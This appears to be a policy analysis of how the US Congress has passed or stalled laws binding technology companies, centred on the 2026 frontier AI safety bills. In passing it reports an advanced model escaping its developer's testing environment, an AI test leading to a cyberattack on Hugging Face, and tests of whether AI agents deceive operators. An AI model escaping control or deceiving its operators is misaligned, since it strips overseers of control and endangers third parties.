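Washington often restricted technology companies in these years without new legislation. Vidal Bustamante and Calidas describe how the Trump and Biden administrations used existing powers to limit exports of advanced technology to China, while Congress funded domestic industry. The Commerce Department applied export controls again in 2026, to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A president can impose such limits without the support of 60 senators, but the next president can lift them just as easily.

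Under Lowi's distinction, the chips and quantum votes are weak evidence of how many senators would support duties on AI developers, even if the same senators talk about China and national security in both debates. Congress can still pass regulation, and has passed some laws that bind technology companies, but those laws need their own explanation.

### Which parts of a safety program could pass as spending?

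A frontier AI safety program needs people who can test models, agreed methods of measurement, research on making models safer, and duties on developers. The government could provide the first three without requiring anything of companies.

| Part of a safety program | Lowi's type | What a developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Money for a federal testing center | Distributive | Nothing |
| Research grants and shared computing | Distributive | Nothing |
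| Voluntary testing standards | Distributive | Nothing, unless a later law or contract requires them |
| Published safety frameworks | Regulatory | Write, publish and follow one |
| Incident reports | Regulatory | Report by a deadline |
| Mandatory outside testing | Regulatory | Give testers access |
| Power to block a release | Regulatory | Hold back a model |

The House Science Committee's votes in June 2026 fit this division closely. The committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The center, part of NIST, is the government's testing office. It began as the AI Safety Institute under Biden, and no law guarantees its existence. Members also voted 29 to 0 to write the National AI Research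 Resource, now a pilot program, into law, and approved several other bills that relied on voluntary guidelines, including one to track flaws in AI systems.

The money involved is small. Congress gave the center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. Obernolte's bill would authorize $20 million a year for six years, or $120 million in total, about a quarter of one percent of the chip subsidies. Obernolte called the amount insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew it. The committee's chair, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but didn't want the funding question to endanger the bill.

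Programs that need little money avoid a budget fight, but they give few members of Congress a reason to push for them. A testing center with a few dozen experts won't bring factories to Ohio. It could end up like the quantum renewal, which everyone in committee supported but nobody hurried to pass. The research resource may have better prospects, because universities in every state could use it.

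Even a bill that only funds research can run into trouble when it touches on the harm a company may cause other people. At the same meeting, the committee considered a bill on measuring how much energy and water data centers use. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, wanted to amend it so that NIST would also study the effects on nearby communities. She said the Republican majority threatened to withdraw the bill if she offered the amendment, and she didn't offer it.

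Some proposals try to join the two kinds of policy. *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with technology executives, members of Congress and their staff, and on a review of 150 AI bills from the 118th Congress. It proposes that government and industry set standards together and that a private market of auditors check whether companies meet them. Companies would remain accountable after harm occurs. The paper also discusses how to stop the industry from capturing the standards body.

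Congress could probably fund the standards body without much resistance. Getting developers audited would be harder, because they have little reason to pay for a strict auditor unless a law, a court or a customer requires one. Making audits mandatory would turn the proposal into regulation, which would face the usual opposition. If audits were voluntary, the most careful developers would probably be the first to buy them.

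Congress could also combine money and rules on the model of the chips law, by attaching safety duties to a benefit that developers want. It could, for example, give federal contracts only to developers that allow outside testing. But leading AI companies can raise tens of billions of dollars from investors, so only a very valuable benefit would persuade a reluctant one. A developer that cut corners could also avoid the duties by declining the benefit.

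There is still a case for passing the spending parts first. As the earlier example of pivotal legislators showed, a weak set of duties can make a stronger set harder to pass. Funding a testing center should not have that effect, because it would leave developers' duties unchanged. The center would also train the staff that any later testing requirement would need. The risk is that members would tell voters they had dealt with AI safety and move on, even though the funding would not require any developer to let the center's staff examine a model.

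## Which laws that bind technology companies have passed?

Congress has sometimes passed laws that impose duties on technology companies without offering them money in return. The table covers five of these laws, none from 2026. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which follows selected AI bills, listed the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 as the only one enacted by August 3, 2026.

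| Law | What companies must do | Main sponsors | Votes | Vehicle | Introduction to signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOSTA (2018) | Not knowingly assist sex trafficking, or face lawsuits and prosecution | Wagner (R), Portman (R), Blumenthal (D) | House 388–25, Senate 97–2 | None, passed alone | 12 months |
| CIRCIA (2022) | Report major cyberattacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 | Peters (D), Portman (R) | Senate 68–31 on the whole package | Government funding | 5½ months |
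| TikTok law (2024) | Stop distributing TikTok unless its Chinese owner sells it | Gallagher (R), Krishnamoorthi (D) | House 352–65 alone, Senate 79–18 on the whole package | Foreign aid | 50 days |
| Data broker law (2024) | Not sell Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries | Pallone (D), McMorris Rodgers (R) | House 414–0 alone, Senate 79–18 on the whole package | Foreign aid | 50 days |
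| TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) | Remove intimate images published without consent within 48 hours of a valid request | Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Senate unanimous, House 409–2 | None, passed alone | 4 months |

The last column makes Congress look faster than it was, because several of these laws followed failed attempts. Trump tried to ban TikTok by executive order in 2020, but courts blocked the ban. Cruz and Klobuchar first introduced their bill in June 2024. The Senate passed it that December, and it almost became law in a year-end funding package, but House leaders dropped it when Trump and Elon Musk attacked the package.

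### How the five laws passed

FOSTA, the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, is the only law Congress has passed that significantly narrows Section 230. Courts had dismissed lawsuits by trafficking victims against Backpage, a classified advertising site, because Section 230 protected the site. FOSTA let victims and states sue websites that knowingly assist, support or facilitate trafficking, according to the summary in LegiScan's *Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act of 2017*. It also made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote prostitution.

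The Internet Association, which represented Google and Facebook, opposed the Senate version until its sponsors limited it to knowing conduct. The i2Coalition, a trade group for web hosting and infrastructure companies, backed a House version that it called "targeted" in its *Statement of Support For Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*. The House then added the Senate's provisions to that version. Only Ron Wyden, who helped write Section 230, and Rand Paul voted against the bill in the Senate.

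Of the five laws, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) is the most similar to frontier AI safety legislation because it requires incident reporting, one of the duties that AI bills propose. It applies to organizations in sectors such as energy, health care and information technology. Congress had relied on companies to report attacks voluntarily until hackers got into federal agencies through SolarWinds software and a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline in 2021.

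Some senators wanted companies to report incidents within 24 hours. Business groups said that was too little time to find out what had happened, and Congress settled on 72 hours. It also barred regulators from using a company's report to take action against that company, which made the requirement easier for companies to accept.

Sponsors failed to get the incident-reporting measure into the defense bill in December 2021. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on March 1, 2022, five days after Russia invaded Ukraine, when members feared Russian cyberattacks on American infrastructure. It became law two weeks later as part of a government funding package, so the 68 votes for that package are weak evidence of support for incident reporting.

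The TikTok law moved fastest. Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi, who led the House committee on competition with China, introduced it on March 5, 2024, and the House passed it eight days later. The bill had 54 cosponsors, 22 of them Democrats, according to ProPublica's *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 118-417* argued for the bill on the grounds that a hostile government could use an app to collect Americans' data, spy on them and spread propaganda. It also noted that the United States had restricted foreign ownership of broadcasters for more than a century.

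The bill then stalled in Maria Cantwell's Senate Commerce Committee. House leaders added it to a package of aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan, and extended ByteDance's deadline to sell from six months to up to a year, as Cantwell had asked. Biden signed the package on April 24 (Thompson Hine, *President Biden Signs Law That Includes Provisions to Ban TikTok*, 2024).

The same package contained the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, which stops data brokers from selling sensitive personal data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. Frank Pallone and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the two House negotiators behind the general privacy bill that collapsed two months later, sponsored it.

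The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Platforms must also remove such images on request, as the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains. Meta, Google and other large companies supported it, and First Lady Melania Trump campaigned for it. Digital rights groups objected that people could use removal requests to take down lawful posts, but only two House members voted against it.

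### Did the failed bills have the same features?

Each of the five laws dealt with one defined problem, and its supporters could point to either identifiable victims or a foreign adversary. No large group of American companies fought the final texts, none of the laws overrode stricter state rules, and all relied on existing agencies. The next table shows whether four bills that have not become law share these features.

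| | One defined problem | Known victims or a foreign adversary | Major US companies fought it | Overrides stricter state laws | Existing federal agency enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five laws | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 2022 privacy bill | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Klobuchar's antitrust bill | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
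| DEFIANCE Act | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Enforcement by an existing agency doesn't explain much about which bills passed, because the stalled privacy, antitrust and child safety bills all had it too. Creating a new agency might still prevent a bill from passing, but none of these cases tests that.

Leaving state law alone isn't enough to pass a bill either, but it did remove an obstacle for the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Almost forty states already had laws on online abuse of this kind, and the federal act set a baseline on top of them, according to Orrick's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law* (2025). State officials therefore had nothing to lose. Privacy bills met far more resistance, even though fewer states had privacy laws, because the bills would have replaced those laws. FOSTA even gave states more power by letting them bring cases that Section 230 had blocked.

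Victims helped pass these laws, but KOSA stalled even though parents whose children had died after being harmed online lobbied for it for years. The difference lies partly in what the bills required of companies. A platform can tell whether it removed an image within 48 hours more easily than whether it took reasonable care to prevent depression, as KOSA would have required. Four of the five laws require or forbid a specific act, and the fifth, FOSTA, punishes only companies that know what they are assisting.

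Congress has been willing to impose the kind of duty found in some AI proposals, such as reporting an incident within 15 days or publishing a safety framework. Proposals for a general duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe seem to have worse prospects because they look more like KOSA.

Company opposition seems to matter most when it comes from American companies. ByteDance fought the TikTok law hard and sent its users notices urging them to call Congress. The calls flooded House offices, and some members took them as proof that the app could be used to manipulate the public. By contrast, Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta could present themselves as the country's defense against China while they lobbied against the antitrust bills.

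A dispute over this year's defense bill may show whether worries about China can also overcome an American company's objections. Senators want the bill to include tighter limits on sales of advanced chips to China, which Nvidia has long opposed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on December 3 that Scott, the Republican chair of the Banking Committee, had endorsed the measures. A related proposal, the Chip Security Act, would make the Commerce Department require devices or inspections that detect smuggled chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, complained that its deadlines had grown longer since the first draft and suspected industry pressure.

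The best evidence that narrow bills pass more easily comes from Pallone and McMorris Rodgers, who tried both approaches in the same months. Their data broker bill passed the House 414 to 0, while their general privacy bill never got a vote in full committee. The bills had the same sponsors, chamber and subject, but the narrow one named a foreign enemy, covered only one kind of company and avoided the disputes over state law and private lawsuits. We can't say which of these advantages mattered most.

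The Senate passed an earlier version of the DEFIANCE Act in 2024 and the current one in January 2026, but the House has acted on neither. The bill would let people shown in sexually explicit deepfakes sue whoever knowingly made or shared them, for $150,000 or more, and would keep state laws that protect victims at least as well, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*. The actress and businesswoman Paris Hilton returned to the Capitol on November 17 to ask for a House vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on deepfake porn bill* (2026).

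The DEFIANCE Act differs from the five laws in relying on private lawsuits, which many House Republicans dislike. But FOSTA also let victims sue, and the DEFIANCE Act's defendants would mostly be individuals, not companies. House leaders may have felt no pressure to act after the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed. If so, passing one narrow law can remove the pressure to pass another.

This reasoning has a weakness because the five laws were chosen from those that passed. Members of Congress introduce many narrow bills with sympathetic victims and no organized opposition, and most die in committee. Including those bills might show that the shared features raise the odds of passage only a little. Five laws are also too few to separate the effects of five features. A proper test would take every bill from the period that would have put a duty on technology companies, score its features before looking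 at the outcome, and then compare the bills that passed with those that failed.

In December 2022 Congress passed the INFORM Consumers Act in the same spending package that left out the antitrust bills. The act makes online marketplaces verify the identity of high-volume sellers, so that stolen goods are harder to sell. It overrides state laws that conflict with it. Amazon opposed an earlier draft but came to support a version with a single national standard. So a law can override some state rules and still pass, at least when few states have rules to defend and the companies prefer the federal one.

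### Did the laws change what companies do?

FOSTA changed behavior quickly, though not always as its sponsors intended. Craigslist closed its personal ads section two days after the Senate vote, before the bill was law. Sex workers said losing such sites made it harder to screen clients and pushed some of them into more dangerous work.

The courts made much less use of the law. FOSTA required the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to study the results. The office reported in 2021 that prosecutors had charged the new crime only once and that no victim had won damages under the provision. The FBI had used older criminal statutes to seize Backpage, the site that inspired the law, five days before Trump signed it.

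The TAKE IT DOWN Act's criminal ban took effect immediately, and LeoDex's *TAKE IT DOWN Act becomes law* reports a first conviction in April 2026. Platforms had until May 19, 2026 to set up their removal systems. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty, and Legisletter's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* notes that Congress extended the agency's authority to nonprofit sites, which it normally can't regulate. Six months is too short to judge how well the removal systems work.

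Around the start of 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok generated intimate images of people without their consent on a mass scale, including images of children. Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes the investigations that followed abroad and the pressure on Congress that led the Senate to pass the DEFIANCE Act. The TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes people who publish such images and makes platforms remove them, but it doesn't require developers to test whether their models will produce them. A frontier AI safety law would have to apply at that earlier stage, and none of the five laws does.

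No one has yet had to report anything under CIRCIA. Congress wrote the 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines into the law but left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to decide which organizations they cover and which attacks count. CISA had two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it. The proposal, published in spring 2024, would cover more than 300,000 organizations. Businesses objected that this was far too many and that they already had to report the same attacks to other regulators.

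CISA missed the final deadline in October 2025. A shutdown of its parent department delayed the rule further, and the agency then aimed for September 2026, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said late that month that officials had given "a lot of attention" to fitting the rule in with existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

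CISA sent the final CIRCIA rule to the White House on October 1, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). That gave companies one more chance to lobby, as the law firm Wiley told its clients in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. In the meantime, CISA added more technical detail to its voluntary reporting form, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). The White House was still reviewing the rule when that article appeared, more than four and a half years after Biden signed the law.

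An AI incident reporting law written the same way could take as long, and the models it was meant to cover would be several generations out of date before the first report arrived. Sponsors could avoid this by defining the covered developers and incidents in the bill itself, as California did. But Congress would then have to settle arguments over those definitions before the vote, and leaving them to an agency is one way sponsors get a bill through.

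The TikTok law shows that even a precise duty with a fixed date can go unenforced. ByteDance had until January 19, 2025 to sell TikTok. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline, rejecting TikTok's free speech challenge. Apple and Google removed the app from their stores, as the law required, and TikTok briefly shut down in the United States.

Trump took office the next day and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. Tech Policy Press' tracker entry, *Protecting Americans From Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*, recorded the law as "temporarily unenforced". Apple and Google restored the app in February after the attorney general assured them that they would not face penalties of up to $5,000 per user. Trump extended the pause several times over the following year, although the law allowed only one 90-day extension, and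 only if a sale was well under way.

In January 2026 a joint venture led by American and allied investors, including Oracle, took over TikTok's US business. ByteDance kept just under the 20 percent stake at which the law would treat the app as foreign-controlled. The law therefore forced a sale, but about a year late and on terms the president negotiated. Critics doubted that the deal ended ByteDance's influence over the recommendation algorithm, which was a main reason for the law.

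Trump will control federal enforcement until January 2029, so any AI safety law passed before then would depend on his administration's willingness to enforce it. A law that state attorneys general could also enforce would be harder for the administration to suspend. FOSTA, the privacy bill and the antitrust bills all gave states such a role. To do the same in an AI bill, its supporters would have to persuade Republicans who want one national rule to let state officials from both parties enforce it.

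## Why did the 2026 talks on a frontier AI safety law stall?

Congress began work on AI rules in 2023 with an agenda much broader than any of the five laws that put duties on technology companies. That fall Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held nine private "insight forums" where executives, researchers, and labor and civil rights leaders advised senators on AI. In May 2024 he and three other senators published a roadmap. They asked for at least $32 billion a year in research funding and left the committees to write any rules.

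John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar wrote the most developed bill of that period. It would have made companies assess the risks of AI systems used in areas such as critical infrastructure and criminal justice. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it in July 2024, along with a bill to write the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing office, into law. Supporters tried to add the institute to year-end legislation, but Republican opposition stopped them. Both bills expired in January 2025, the month Thune became majority leader. Congress spent much of 2025 arguing over whether to block state AI laws.

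### From the March framework to the FRONTIER Act

In March 2026 the White House published a framework for AI legislation that favored one national standard over separate state laws. Any bill based on it would need Democratic votes in the Senate. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the testing center bill, spent months looking for a Democrat willing to support an AI bill that overrode state laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI. He finally persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had convinced her to act.

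In early June they released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which sponsors publish for comment before introducing a bill. It ran to nearly 300 pages and covered cybersecurity, the workforce, education, research and international cooperation as well as catastrophic risk. The draft also absorbed several older bills, including the one to authorize the testing office, as the law firm DLA Piper noted in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. Frontier developers' main duty was to publish a safety framework. In return, the draft would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

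The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Because the draft was so long, many groups found something in it to dislike, as had happened with the general privacy bills.

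Obernolte and Trahan responded on July 23 with a pared-down bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which dealt only with the most advanced models. It had a narrower limit on state laws and stronger audit rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of AI developers, had been worried about the June draft but called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduced.

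The FRONTIER Act had six sponsors, three from each party. *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, gives their reasons. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the bill imperfect but wanted one that could become law in this Congress. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed out that an advanced model had escaped its developer's testing environment that same week. That month, an OpenAI test led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

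### What would the FRONTIER Act require?

The bill divides developers into three groups by the size of their models, revenue and spending. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the thresholds. Each group must also meet the duties of the groups above it in the table.

| Group | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
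| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, pass a yearly outside audit and report catastrophic risks, even from models used only inside the company |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years | Hire a federally licensed verifier to assess its safety measures continuously |

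The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve a weapon, a serious crime committed by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. This narrow definition avoids the disputes over speech that hurt Klobuchar's antitrust bill and KOSA.

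The yearly audit checks whether a developer follows its own framework. The verifier has the harder job of judging whether the developer's safety measures are good enough, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. This would fix a weakness of the California act, which lets each company decide how strict its promises are. But the verifier must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

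Fines would run up to $1 million per violation per day, so a company that ignored a requirement for 30 days could owe $30 million. California's cap is $1 million per violation. The US attorney general and any state attorney general who opted in could seek the fines.

The commerce secretary could also suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only if the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then appeal to the federal courts in Washington.

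According to the summary, the bill would also bar federal officials from restricting a frontier model on those grounds in any other way. That clause would limit the president as well as the companies. The Commerce Department had already used export controls on Anthropic's models in 2026, and a president who wants to keep that discretion would have a reason to oppose the bill. The bill might also appeal to members of Congress who want to take power back from the White House. Philip Wallach thought Congress might find enough votes to override a veto of that kind of bill.

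The strongest duty would take the longest to start because no company could hire a licensed verifier until the Commerce Department had written the licensing rules. The bill would give the department 180 days to write them. The cybersecurity agency CISA missed the deadline for its incident reporting rule even though Congress had given it about three and a half years.

### The September draft in the Senate

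In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. Thune, Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, were negotiating a bill of their own. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites people familiar with the talks, who said Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motivation and the bill was the only realistic chance before the midterms. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators might introduce it the following week.

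On paper, the talks had advantages that the Big Tech bills lacked. Thune controlled the Senate floor and Cruz the committee, while in 2022 the antitrust sponsors had to persuade a majority leader who doubted they had the votes. Cruz and Klobuchar had also worked together on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in 2025.

The draft went further than the FRONTIER Act in two ways. Developers would have had a duty of care, like the one in KOSA, to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could also have blocked the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could have challenged the decision in court (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The commerce secretary could have asked developers to prove that they were taking reasonable precautions (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*,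 2026). Senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests, and had not published any text.

The negotiators' differences were public within a day of the hopeful reports. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wrote on X that she had concerns about the talks, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026).

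On September 14 Thune said that Congress "has a job to do" and that guardrails for frontier models made sense to him. He also asked for a "light touch" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). Trump, by contrast, had dismissed the warnings as a "hoax" and posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress "may need to do something", but a day later he said the companies could regulate themselves.

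No bill emerged in the next two weeks. John Kennedy of Louisiana planned to ask for unanimous consent for a measure that would require a kill switch under the companies' control. He said anything larger would be impossible before the midterms and probably in the lame duck session too (Everett and Gold 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the talks had stalled and that the committee would not act before the election. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill", Cruz said (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

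### How do the proposals differ?

Members of Congress had meanwhile produced several other plans, and more came after the election. The table lists the main ones as they stood on December 4.

| Proposal | What developers would have to do | Who would enforce it | Backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Publish safety frameworks and model reports, report incidents, accept outside audits and verification | Commerce Department, US attorney general, state attorneys general who opt in | Three House members from each party |
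| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Accept evaluation by independent verifiers, with no binding federal safety standards | New regulator in the Commerce Department, with power to block dangerous models | Trahan (D) |
| Senate draft, September | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Commerce secretary could demand proof, and the government could block releases | Thune and Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) |
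| Cantwell's framework, October | Meet federal standards, pass an independent audit before release, allow continuous testing, report incidents | Not settled, with civil or criminal penalties possible | Cantwell (D) |
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | Submit advanced models to a federal testing program | Energy Department | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) |
| Lieu–Moran shutdown bill | Be able to shut a model down | Department of Homeland Security, which could order a shutdown in an emergency | Lieu (D), Moran (R) |
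| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Admit government evaluators, meet federal safety standards, stay within limits on the growth of capabilities | Commerce secretary, with power to block releases | Beyer and Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) |
| MONITOR Act | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Schiff (D) |

The plans differ most on who should test the models. Josh Hawley wants the Energy Department to do it, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. The FRONTIER and MONITOR acts would rely on government-approved private organizations.

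The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) describes a framework in which NIST writes the standards and both government and independent experts run the tests. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), an aide said that testing whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon might require people with national security expertise, while private testers might be better at finding out whether AI agents deceive their operators. This could be a workable compromise between Klobuchar, who insists that developers work with government experts, and Cruz, who has spoken of "independent judges".

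A second disagreement is about when the government should step in. The July FRONTIER Act and the Lieu–Moran bill would let it stop a model only in an emergency. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released. In the earlier hypothetical example, this kind of licensing was at 100 on the scale, far beyond what a reluctant president would sign.

The draft SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, which could revive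 the dispute over lawsuits that helped stop the privacy bills.

The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed the act in March 2027, developers would face most of its requirements from September 2028, just before the next presidential election.

### Which causes mattered most?

News reports from September point to five causes: the president's opposition, disagreement about how strict the law should be, the election calendar, rivalry between committees, and the lack of a bill with enough backers. These causes overlap, but the order of events helps to separate them.

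Trump's position looks like the main cause of the stall, since he could veto a bill and Republican leaders seldom want to embarrass their own president. In Keith Krehbiel's model, he is one of the pivots who can block a law. But in his September posts, Trump objected mainly to sharing power, writing that he already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies.

His administration was using that power. In August the White House gave a few technology companies an outline of a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models before release, but did not publish the details. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked to see them, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued. By December, according to Hashim and colleagues, the administration's approach amounted to requiring approval before release, and its Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, had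 given developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

If developers already answer to the White House, a law would add less to their duties than it seems to, while taking discretion away from the president. Trump could therefore accept strict rules in practice and still veto a mild bill. A future president could drop the current rules overnight, which is the main argument for putting them into law. Hawley said he wanted to add "a little more process" to the administration's informal testing, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

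Trump's opposition is a weak explanation for the September stall. Gold reported the disagreements in the Senate talks on September 11, three days before Trump's post about a strong and smart president. Thune kept negotiating after the post, and Cruz blamed the lack of a bipartisan agreement. Neither cited the president. Trump's opposition probably gave senators less reason to reach a deal, since they had no assurance that he would sign it.

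Disagreement over how strict the law should be fits the evidence better. Cantwell opposed the light-touch approach that Thune wanted, and she opposed overriding state laws if the federal standards were weak. Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican who rejected Trump's "hoax" remark, thought the industry should design its own rules first and Congress could then write some of them into law. Sarah Binder has found that a shortage of centrists raises gridlock, so trouble would be expected here.

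In September several Republicans seemed to want at least some duties, and Krehbiel's model predicts a modest law under that condition. Existing state laws may be one reason no such law passed. For Cantwell, a weak federal law that displaced California's and New York's could be worse than no federal law. Cruz wanted a federal standard to deal with what he called the "patchwork" of state laws, so the dispute over how strict a federal law should be was also about whether it should displace state laws.

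Choosing a duty of care probably made agreement harder, since the House had already refused to accept the one in KOSA. The September draft added a power to block models, which none of the five laws that bind technology companies gives to a safety regulator. The senators also had little time to reach agreement.

### How much did the calendar matter?

Cruz had scheduled a committee markup on AI before the August recess, then canceled it to focus on child safety. The committee approved KOSA on August 5. When Congress returned in mid-September after five weeks away, House Republican leaders gave no sign of keeping members in Washington beyond that week to work on AI. Senate Majority Whip John Barrasso said he did not expect a vote, citing the short work period and other priorities. Republican senators barely discussed AI at their weekly policy lunch on September 15, according to several who attended.

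Floor time goes mostly to the short list of priorities that Curry and Lee describe. Few senators had made frontier AI a priority until Coxon resigned, and by then they had little time left. Congress acted quickly after September 11, but those attacks had already killed thousands of people. Coxon warned of a disaster that might happen, and the July attack on Hugging Face caused far less visible harm.

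An election also gives the party that expects to gain a reason to wait. House Democrats were already planning a select committee on AI, with subpoena power, in case they won the chamber. Some Democrats may have expected a better bill in January. There is no direct evidence that this affected the Senate talks, and Subramanyam wanted to pass something in this Congress, so not all Democrats were waiting.

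The election calendar explains why there was no vote before November 3, since Cruz had said that any markup would have to happen in the lame duck session. But there was still no deal a month later, so the disagreement was probably about substance. On December 4, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier AI bills, and the draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar was not among them.

### Did committees get in each other's way?

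The Senate Commerce Committee oversees the Commerce Department, where most of these bills would put the new regulator. Hawley's bill would give the work to the Energy Department, and the Lieu–Moran bill would give shutdown powers to Homeland Security. Each choice favors a different set of committees. Trahan said she wanted the job in the Commerce Department, "out in the open", rather than inside the national security agencies.

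Cantwell's absence from the Senate talks was a more immediate problem. She had given Cruz and Thune feedback in the past but was not negotiating with them in September. She had rejected the 2022 privacy deal when she was chair. In 2026 Republicans held the majority, so she could not block a markup, but she could discourage Democrats whose votes the bill needed for cloture.

Several Democrats want a new committee to coordinate the work. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico proposed a Senate select committee on AI on September 29, the same day the talks stalled (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). John Hickenlooper of Colorado repeated the idea on November 19 in a letter to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who were competing to lead the Senate Democrats. The letter asked for a "day-one plan" that would support outside testing, address cyber and biological risks and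 consider a ban on recursive self-improvement (Office of Sen. Hickenlooper, 2026). Van Hollen replied with a plan for a joint House-Senate committee, mandatory independent evaluations and liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). He lost the leadership race to Schumer on December 1.

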